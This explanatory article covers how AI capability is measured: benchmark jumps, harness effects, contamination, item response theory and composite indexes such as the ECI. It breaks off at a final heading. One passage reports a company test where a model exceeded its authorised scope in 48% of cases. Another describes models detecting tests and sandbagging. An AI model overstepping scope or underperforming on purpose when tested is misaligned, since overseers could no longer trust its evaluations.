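# Benchmark jumps, emergent skills and distance to human level as indicators of where AI capability is heading

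## What does it mean to track AI capability?

Tracking AI capability means measuring what AI systems can do and repeating the measurement as new systems appear. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and write prose and computer code. Many now also work as agents, using software that gives the model access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps with little human help. People who follow progress at the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) rely mainly on sudden rises in test scores, skills that earlier models lacked, and comparisons with human performance.

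### How a model gets a score

The usual test of AI capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is one of the simpler benchmarks to run. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects the results, uses it to explain the steps. The evaluator puts each question and its four possible answers into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model through a company's servers, uses a text-matching program to extract the chosen letter from the reply, and counts the correct letters.

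Even here, the code libraries that evaluators commonly use have different prompt wording and different settings for "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is. Epoch AI varied both for one model and got average scores between 74% and 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant on so few questions. Some providers' servers also returned empty or cut-off replies, and an evaluator who does not notice will count those as wrong answers.

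Testing an agent involves far more choices. The harness, which many writers call a scaffold, is the software around the model during a test. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it as three procedures. One selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model receives, one carries out the model's actions and updates the state of the run, and one ends the run. Under this definition, an agent is a model plus its harness, and a score measures the two together.

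A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that runs the model during the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and its score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of dropping them.

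Two months later ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the benchmark, tested a newer OpenAI model both ways. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7% under the standard harness and 99.9% under one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that most press coverage, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. When both models use the standard harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large but smaller than the press comparison suggested.

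It is less clear how far this case generalises. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. Their best example is from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, its developer's own product. The six leading models under the standard harness were within 4.9 points of each other. But this is a position paper, and it collects cases where the effect is large. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models under three harnesses on all 642 of its tasks and found that the harness mainly changed how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the models used. Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under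 one harness and 2.6 million under another. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models, found that no harness was best for all of them and that the share of tasks one model fully completed varied by 13.5 points across harnesses. If two agents score a few points apart under different or unstated harnesses, a reader probably cannot tell which model is better.

Test scores also depend on how much compute a model may use during the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents token budgets of different sizes, and its *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. But on the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suspects that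 extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running the code it wrote.

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through better prompts and tools, larger budgets and repeated attempts. If the score is still rising when the evaluator stops, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Scores can also be too high, most importantly because of contamination, where the test questions appeared in the model's training data.

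### Level, rate and date

People often mix up three kinds of claim based on benchmark scores. The first is about level, meaning what a system can do today, and requires one well-run test. The second is about rate, meaning how fast the level is changing. It requires testing several models from different dates under the same conditions, on a scale whose steps are equal. The third is about date, meaning when some future level will arrive. It requires all of that, plus a definition of the target and the assumption that the rate will hold.

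AISI's cybersecurity results show how an error in measuring current capability carries over into a forecast date. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, here 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. The current frontier has a horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. Assume the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, which was AISI's earlier estimate at the smaller budget. Reaching 160 hours, a working month, would then take 6.3 doublings (about 30 months) from 2 hours, or 3.5 doublings (about 17 months) from 14 hours. The choice of budget alone therefore moves the date by more than a year. It also affects the estimated growth rate, since AISI found that the trend for models of the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

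The definition of the target can move a forecast date much further than that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites a large survey of AI experts. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though the two might seem to be nearly the same event. Rewording a single definition shifted the answers by ten to fifteen years.

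A jump in a benchmark score is evidence about the level of AI capability, because the newer model completes more of the benchmark's tasks than the older one did. It is weak evidence of the rate of progress until there are scores from later models. When Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored far above the trend on AISI's cyber tasks in May 2026, AISI wrote that it could not yet tell whether this was an isolated break or a new, faster trend.

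An emergent skill also indicates the level of capability, usually by whether a system has the skill or not. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent capabilities as ones that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. By that definition, nobody could have predicted from earlier scores when they would appear. They are useful to forecasters mainly as a warning of how wrong a smooth extrapolation can be.

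Distance to human level measures capability against an outside reference point. Unlike benchmark jumps and emergent skills, it provides a target whose date can be forecast. The reference point must be defined, because "human" may mean a median member of the public or a leading specialist. ARC Prize had roughly 500 ordinary people test its games and, for each game level, used the median number of actions among those who finished it. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. Forecasting when a remaining gap will close also requires a rate of progress, and both the gap and the rate must be measured on a scale where a point means the same amount everywhere.

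### What kind of number a score is

That last condition is harder to meet than it looks. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first has given 50% more correct answers but isn't necessarily 50% better at maths. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) uses this example to distinguish the types of scale.

An ordinal scale gives only an order, as in "she is probably better than he is." An interval scale also has equal steps. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as seconds or kelvins, has equal steps and a true zero, and "twice as much" is meaningful only on this kind of scale.

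A test score measures the number of correct answers on a ratio scale, but it may only rank the ability behind them. If the first six questions on the maths test are sums and the last four are proofs, going from 4 to 6 marks might take an afternoon's practice, and going from 6 to 7 several years. The same holds for a benchmark. The claim that model A is better than model B is fairly reliable even when the test is rough. But the claim that progress has doubled in speed compares the sizes of steps, so it needs an interval scale, and Lewis argues that no current measure of AI capability provides one.

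At the ends of a benchmark's range, scores do not even rank models reliably. A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that weak and middling models all score near zero, so a score of zero does not show that a model completely lacks the ability. A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that strong models all score near the maximum. A benchmark whose best scores have reached that state is saturated, and a slowdown just below 100% does not show that progress has stalled. AISI's cyber suite reached its ceiling in May 2026, when the newest models solved nearly all of its longest tasks and the upper error bars on their time horizons became very wide. The longest task was then 12 hours, so unless AISI has added longer ones since, the 14-hour estimate above extrapolates beyond the suite.

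Test designers have to trade precision against range. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, illustrates this with a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If all the questions have about the same difficulty, the benchmark separates models near that level very finely but is useless elsewhere. If the questions span a wide range of difficulty, it covers more models, but it has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, so a long record of progress has to combine several tests.

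A latent capability is an ability that statisticians estimate from scores on many tests because nobody observes it directly, much as psychologists estimate general intelligence. Capability indexes do this by combining each model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several checks, including whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, whether the results agree with other tests of the same ability, and whether they predict performance in real settings.

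Researchers often skip these checks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that most report a good score on maths problems as if it were an ability to reason mathematically. ARC Prize was more careful with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score. It called the result a step change, but added that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. It also said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

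### Who uses the measurements, and what they leave out

Forecasters mostly want to know when AI will reach a given capability. AI laboratories need to know what level a model has already reached, because many have published safety frameworks that require specific precautions once a model reaches a stated capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Several of them released new models that year with extra safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Underestimating a model is the dangerous error in such decisions, so the laboratory should try as hard as it can to elicit the model's full capability. For ranking models, it is better to test them all with the same modest harness. A single published score therefore rarely serves both purposes.

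Governments need to know both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, because they have to decide which risks to prepare for and how soon to revise their plans. Some, like the British government, test frontier models themselves. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to specify in advance which observations would require them to rethink their plans. Two of their examples are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and the automation of more than half of AI research.

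These indicators concern capability, which is what a system can do. Safety also depends on propensity, which is what a system tends to do. A model may be able to break into a computer but never try, while a less skilled model may try often. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A better capability score is not evidence of better alignment, so the two need separate tests.

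Capability and propensity also need different kinds of proof. One genuine success can show that a model is capable of something, but a propensity is a frequency, and it depends on the situations the evaluator picks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. These are the company's figures for its own products. They look like a real improvement, but how much the 0% shows depends on the number of runs. No violations in 100 independent runs would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 3%, and at that rate an agent that performs thousands of tasks a day would overstep many times.

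A worse problem, which more runs do not fix, is that a model can behave differently when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use. Such a model can look better aligned than it is. It can also perform below its abilities on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and its propensities then distort the capability score too.

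## When does a jump in a benchmark score show a jump in ability?

A model's score can leap while its ability grows at a steady pace, because on most tests an S-shaped curve links the two. Statisticians usually write it as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, and D is the test's difficulty, the ability at which a model scores 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the score climbs around that point. Suppose a test has D = 150 and a = 0.2, and each of seven successive models is 5 points more able than the last.

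| Ability | Score | Rise over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 5% | – |
| 140 | 12% | 7 points |
| 145 | 27% | 15 points |
| 150 | 50% | 23 points |
| 155 | 73% | 23 points |
| 160 | 88% | 15 points |
| 165 | 95% | 7 points |

Each model improves on the last by the same amount, but scores barely change while ability is below about 135, then rise 46 points in two releases, then level off. The jump is steeper on a more discriminating test. With a = 0.6, the score goes from 5% to 95% as ability rises from 145 to 155.

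Running the formula backwards converts a score s into an ability: C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/a. On the example test, going from 50% to 52% takes 0.4 points of ability, and going from 97% to 99% takes 5.6. A small rise near the ceiling may therefore reflect a large improvement. It may also be luck, since on a test of 100 questions the standard error at 97% is 1.7 percentage points. (Estimating a and D for real tests requires the results of many models on many benchmarks.)

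### The ARC-AGI-3 scores on the curve

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, had one of the steepest rises of 2026. When the benchmark was released in March, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50% (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, as The Decoder reported in July in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. All these scores use the standard harness. The last column of the table converts each gain into ability with the formula above.

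| Model | Score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in ability, if a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 | 6.8 |

Each gain in percentage points is much larger than the one before, but the last gain in ability is smaller than either of the two before it. This holds for any value of a, which only rescales the column. The conversion from score to ability is rough, because an ARC-AGI-3 score is not a share of correct answers. Still, large and fairly even steps in ability would produce this sequence of scores, so it does not require a sudden break between any two models.

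Ratios of scores mislead when the earlier score is near zero, because a tiny gain can then multiply the score. Alberto calls GPT-5.6 Sol 20 times better than GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%. By the same arithmetic, Astra is only twice as good as Opus 5.

The scoring rule makes leaps even more likely. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and a successor that matches the baseline gets 100%. Later levels also count for more, and in a five-level game the last one is worth a third of the total. ARC Prize has also observed that once a frontier model works out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A game's score therefore tends to go from near zero to near the maximum in one step.

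A change to the scoring rule can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the original results in March, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leading on 0.37% and Opus 4.6 on 0.25%. The baseline then was the second-best of ten human players. In April, ARC Prize published a revised paper with a more lenient baseline, in which Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%, double its earlier score but a gain of only a quarter of a percentage point.

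### A different harness

Astra's other score from the same day, 99.9%, came from the provider adapter, the harness that uses a developer's own memory features. With the same adapter and reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7%, which TNW notes is 34 points higher than its score at maximum reasoning under the standard harness.

Under the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%). This may be because the harness discards private reasoning but keeps the visible reply, so a model can access more of its earlier reasoning if that reasoning was in its reply.

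*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested when losing old messages hurts a model's performance. A small OpenAI model played 200 short episodes in which it saw a fact early and needed it much later, choosing from ten options. With the full history, it was always right. When the harness dropped old messages but let the model look the fact up again, the model did so and was still always right. When it could not look the fact up, it was right 7.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, much of what a player needs is conclusions drawn from earlier moves, and the game never displays those conclusions again.

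Lencevicius also tested which differences between the harnesses contributed to the gap for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The mean score was 9 under the standard harness and 72 under the adapter. Summarising old messages instead of dropping them brought the mean to 63 when the prompt still included an invitation for the model to write notes to itself, and to 36 without that invitation. These intermediate figures are uncertain because the study counted only one run per game and setup, and two runs of the same setup on one game scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also picked games known to have a large gap. The existence of the gap is more certain, because it also appears in ARC Prize's published runs of the same model on all 25 public games, where Gemini won nine games with the adapter and none with the standard harness.

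The like-for-like comparison for progress since March is 0.50% against 62.7%, though a difference in prompts may have affected even this. In the March paper, models were told that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. In the standard harness, which Lencevicius ran in October, they are also asked to include any context they want to keep. That one sentence may have raised Gemini's score by 27 points in the summarising setup, so it would be useful to rerun Opus 4.6 with the current wording.

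A harness built with knowledge of the games can produce a much bigger jump. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost.

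### Different or faulty questions

The same Decoder article describes Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings as beating Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different harnesses and different games. OpenAI used the 25 public games, while ARC Prize's official scores come from 55 private games that it deliberately made harder. Under the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

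The questions in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, changed while scores were rising. In July 2025 the best score was about 5% on the original 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September that Astra had scored 97.6% on the new set, missing one problem, and had then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. OpenAI rounds the score to 98% and describes the benchmark as saturated.

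The corrections explain at most a few points of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. In the worst case, 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had answer keys that marked a correct solution wrong, and a score of 5% on the whole set would be about 9% on the sound problems. The corrections matter far more for scores near the ceiling. In the same worst case, a model that could solve every problem would have scored 58% before June and 100% afterwards, with no change in ability. So it is unsafe to compare a score of 50% or 60% on the old set with a later score on the new one.

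Faulty questions are worse when the answers have also leaked. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

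The two findings together make high scores hard to interpret. About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are faulty. If their tests rejected every valid solution except the expected one, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%. A model could score much higher only by luck or by remembering what the tests required. The tests probably accept some other valid solutions, so the limit is somewhat higher. But a rise from 80% to 90% could easily come from memorisation, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

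### Training aimed at the format

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without seeing the test questions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a simple method for the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which use puzzles made of coloured grids. The developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of these puzzles, a new one from the private test set resembles puzzles the model has practised, so the model has much less to work out.

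ARC Prize believes that this has happened, either by accident or on purpose. It cites a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning that referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the correct colours in the ARC format, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. This shows that the model had learned the format well, but not how much of its score came from that knowledge.

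The same question applies to the jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public. ARC Prize attributed its 30.2% score to better logical reasoning. Guanghan Ning found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games that Ning maintains. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. It stated the hidden rules of one game built from common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

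The Decoder reports that Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, and adds that Witness cannot show what Anthropic trained on. The pattern is suggestive, but two games are very little evidence. It's also possible that Opus 5 learned to reason better about puzzle games, in a way that carries over to similar games but not much further. In that case the ability is real but narrower than the benchmark's name implies.

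### More compute per answer

A developer can also raise a score by spending more per task. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment, reports that OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the ARC benchmarks, at $200 per task, and 88% at more than $1,000 per task. The score rose 13 points without a new model. The comment also reports that Gemini 3 Pro later scored 75% for $0.49 per task. Comparing only the two 75% scores would miss this 400-fold fall in cost.

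A run with more reasoning can cost less, though. Under the standard harness, Astra's run on the private games cost $49,791 with no reasoning and $26,098 at the maximum reasoning setting.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 gain can and cannot show

OpenAI and ARC Prize mostly agree about what happened but emphasize different parts of it. On its launch page, OpenAI says that Astra has saturated ARC-AGI-3 and reports the 99.9% score from the adapter. This fits the argument it made about Sol in July, that evaluators should use the same settings as customers because otherwise they test a setup nobody uses. OpenAI also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who wrote that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

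The last three words of that quotation matter to ARC Prize because it sees the two harnesses as measuring different things. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory its developer designed for it, and the standard harness measures whether a model can decide for itself what to write down and keep. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to decide this for itself, and Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness leaves room for improvement. ARC Prize also says it was wrong to expect that models would still need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

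The evidence points to a large, real gain in the ability to work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, Astra had no specialised help from the standard harness, and a rise from under 1% to 62.7% is too large to be explained by noise or small changes in the prompt.

The size of the gain in general ability is much less certain, partly because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Astra also came out more than five months after the format became public, and neither company's account establishes how much practice on similar games contributed. ARC Prize tests outside companies' models by sending its 55 "semi-private" games to their servers, and it acknowledges a small risk of leaks. It keeps another 55 games fully private for a competition that runs openly downloadable models offline, so a commercial model like Astra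 can't enter.

### Checks on a jump

Several checks can distinguish a real jump from an artefact. The simplest is to run the old and new models under the same harness. Running both models under both harnesses is better, since a harness may help a strong model more than a weak one. ARC Prize has said it will publish results from both harnesses from now on.

Benchmark makers are using more private questions, which guard against leaks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models with an index of several benchmarks, added more private test sets in September "to prevent gaming" and dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. It says that version 5 of the index, released on 27 October, is the first in which most of the content is private. But outsiders cannot inspect private questions for faults, and the SWE-bench audit suggests that they would often find some. Keeping questions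 private also doesn't prevent models from being trained on the benchmark's format.

Comparing models at equal cost requires plotting scores against spending, as ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* does. Astra's adapter result scored higher than its standard result and cost less, at $18,817, so extra spending does not explain the gain. The adapter run still cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

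A second test of the same skill is probably the most informative check, and people run it least often. It should come from a different author and use a different format, as Witness does. If Astra gained as much on such a test as on ARC-AGI-3, training on the format would be a poor explanation for the gain. Another run on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter could add little, because the score is already close to the maximum.

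The last check is to record how long people take on the same questions. If a new model's extra successes are mostly on questions that take people longer than the ones older models could solve, its ability has probably grown. Gains from leaks or corrected answer keys would not be expected to follow that order. Human times also help show what a saturated score means. ARC Prize's testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, so a score of 99.9% means success on problems that take people roughly ten minutes each. But problems that are quick for people are not always easy for machines. ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take a person about 30 seconds on average, yet AI systems struggled with them from 2019 to 2024. If a model's new successes do not follow the order of human times, that is a reason to look for leaks and faulty questions, but it does not prove they exist.

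## How are many benchmarks joined into one capability scale?

A long record of progress has to link several benchmarks, but models from different years were often not tested on the same ones. In maths scores collected by Epoch AI, for example, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, in March 2023. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. The data include no GSM8K score for GPT-5 and no FrontierMath score for GPT-4, probably because the first would be near 100% and the second near 0%. OTIS Mock AIME is the only one of the three with a score for both models, and GPT-4's score on it is near zero.

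Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies these methods to AI models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI starts with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each benchmark, and a score between 0 and 1 wherever a result exists. It runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. It leaves out tests that only rate models against each other, the way chess players are rated, because those ratings do not run from 0 to 1.

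The index assumes that scores follow the S-curve from the previous section. Each model has one capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a discrimination, a, which Epoch AI calls the slope. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores in the table. It has to estimate them all at once because they depend on each other. A score of 60% is impressive only if the test is hard. We can tell that a test is hard when capable models do badly on it, and we can tell that those models are capable from their scores on other tests.

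The scores alone cannot fix the scale, because the formula depends only on a(C − D). Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The ECI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. In theory, a 10-point rise is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this.

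### A case with three models and two tests

Suppose model X took only an easy test, model Z took only a hard test, and model Y took both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability before anchoring | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | – | 0 | 130 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 | 140 |
| Z | – | 73% | 4 | 150 |

If both tests have a slope of 1, a score of 50% puts a model level with the test, 73% puts it 1 unit above, 88% puts it 2 units above, and 27% puts it 1 unit below.

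If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, X is at 0 and Y is at 2. Y is 1 unit below the hard test, so the hard test is at 3. Z is 1 unit above the hard test, at 4. Z is therefore 4 units more capable than X, although they never took the same test. If X and Z are the anchors, at 130 and 150, each unit is worth 5 points and Y is at 140.

The comparison between X and Z depends entirely on Y. If a poor harness cut Y's score on the hard test from 27% to 12%, the hard test would seem to be at 4 and Z at 5. The gap between X and Z would grow by a quarter, even though neither model's scores had changed. The slopes also affect the models' positions. If the hard test had a slope of 2, Z would be at 3, and Y would get 143 instead of 140 after anchoring. Four scores are too few to determine the slopes, so the real index needs many models that have taken several of the same tests.

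The program that calculates the ECI uses Bayesian statistics to handle the remaining uncertainty. It produces thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the scores. A model's ECI is the average of its values across these sets, and its published interval covers the middle 90% of them. The two anchor models have no interval because they are fixed at 130 and 150 in every set. The program also gives each benchmark its own noise level, so a surprising score counts for less on an erratic test than on a consistent one. It doesn't use release dates or amounts of training compute, so any upward trend comes from the scores.

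The estimated slopes vary widely. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |

A model's ECI has to rise by about 13 points for its ARC-AGI score to go from 20% to 80%, and by about 35 points for the same gain on WeirdML, so WeirdML remains informative over a wider range of ECI. Tables like this also give some meaning to an ECI score, which is otherwise an abstract number.

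### How well the index fits, and how sparse its data are

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version of the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That version used least squares, which finds the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Google DeepMind, which develops some of the models, paid for the work and provided two of the five researchers.

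The resulting order of models broadly matched users' experience, but that is a weak check. A more informative check is how well one number per model can reproduce the scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81, meaning that the predictions accounted for about 81% of the variation. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it was 0.71. The program had already used these scores to estimate the capabilities, so the R² values do not show how well it would predict new ones.

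Ho and colleagues checked the index against outside data, the time horizons measured by the research organisation METR. Using about 60% of the models in METR's data, they fitted a line linking capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then used it to predict the time horizons of the other models, with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Six of these benchmarks did better than the index, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data.

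This supports the index as a summary of capability, though 0.85 is probably weaker evidence than it looks. Newer models tend to have both higher capability estimates and longer time horizons, and two measures that rise over time will correlate even if they have little else in common. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a harder test.

The table of scores is also mostly empty. The paper had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or 19%. In *LLM Benchmarks*, aidanvyas reports that each model in a personal dataset has scores on between 4 and 21 of the 37 index benchmarks, with a median of 8.

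Developers can choose to report the tests on which their models do well, so the gaps are not random. Including tests from Epoch AI and independent leaderboards reduces this bias, because they publish results regardless of the outcome. Including these tests does not help when a developer has trained a model specifically for popular benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that developers do this more with open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the index may understate the lead of proprietary models.

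A model can enter the current index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This keeps out models whose scores carry little information, but it could delay a rating for a new model that is too strong for most existing tests. Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models score near zero on them.

Globaia, which charts the ECI data, puts the current frontier at 174. That is 24 points above GPT-5, more than the gap between the two anchor models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives an earlier leader, Gemini 3 Pro, a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the interval around 174 is about as wide, a lead of two or three points over the next model would be weak evidence of greater capability.

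A model's ECI can also change without new test results for that model, because each update re-estimates the whole table. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 125.7 in an older Epoch AI table, while Globaia's chart starts from GPT-4 at 122. Part of that difference may come from using different versions of GPT-4, since a later version scored 122.2 in the older table.

### A weighted average instead

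Artificial Analysis, the company that ranks models, uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index. It gives each test a fixed weight and averages the scores. Version 5, released on 27 October, uses the following weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Test | What a model has to do | Weight | Private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Tasks from office projects that last several weeks | 15% | Yes |
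| AutomationBench-AA | Work across several business applications | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes that a software project would accept | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on a command line | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks on a command line | 15% | No |
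| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts (10%) and avoid made-up answers (5%) | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% | No |

The private tests add up to 60% of the index, compared with 40% in version 4.2 in September.

The weights are a judgement about which kinds of work matter. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. In the ECI, by contrast, each benchmark's influence depends mostly on the data. The weighted average is easier to check. Its inputs are also more consistent, because the company tests all the models itself under the same conditions.

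Averaging also requires every test to have a score between 0 and 100%, and AA-Briefcase does not produce one. It compares models' work and turns the results into an Elo rating, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 66% and contributes 9.8 points to its index score. A different divisor would change how many points the same work contributes.

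### What happens when the tests change

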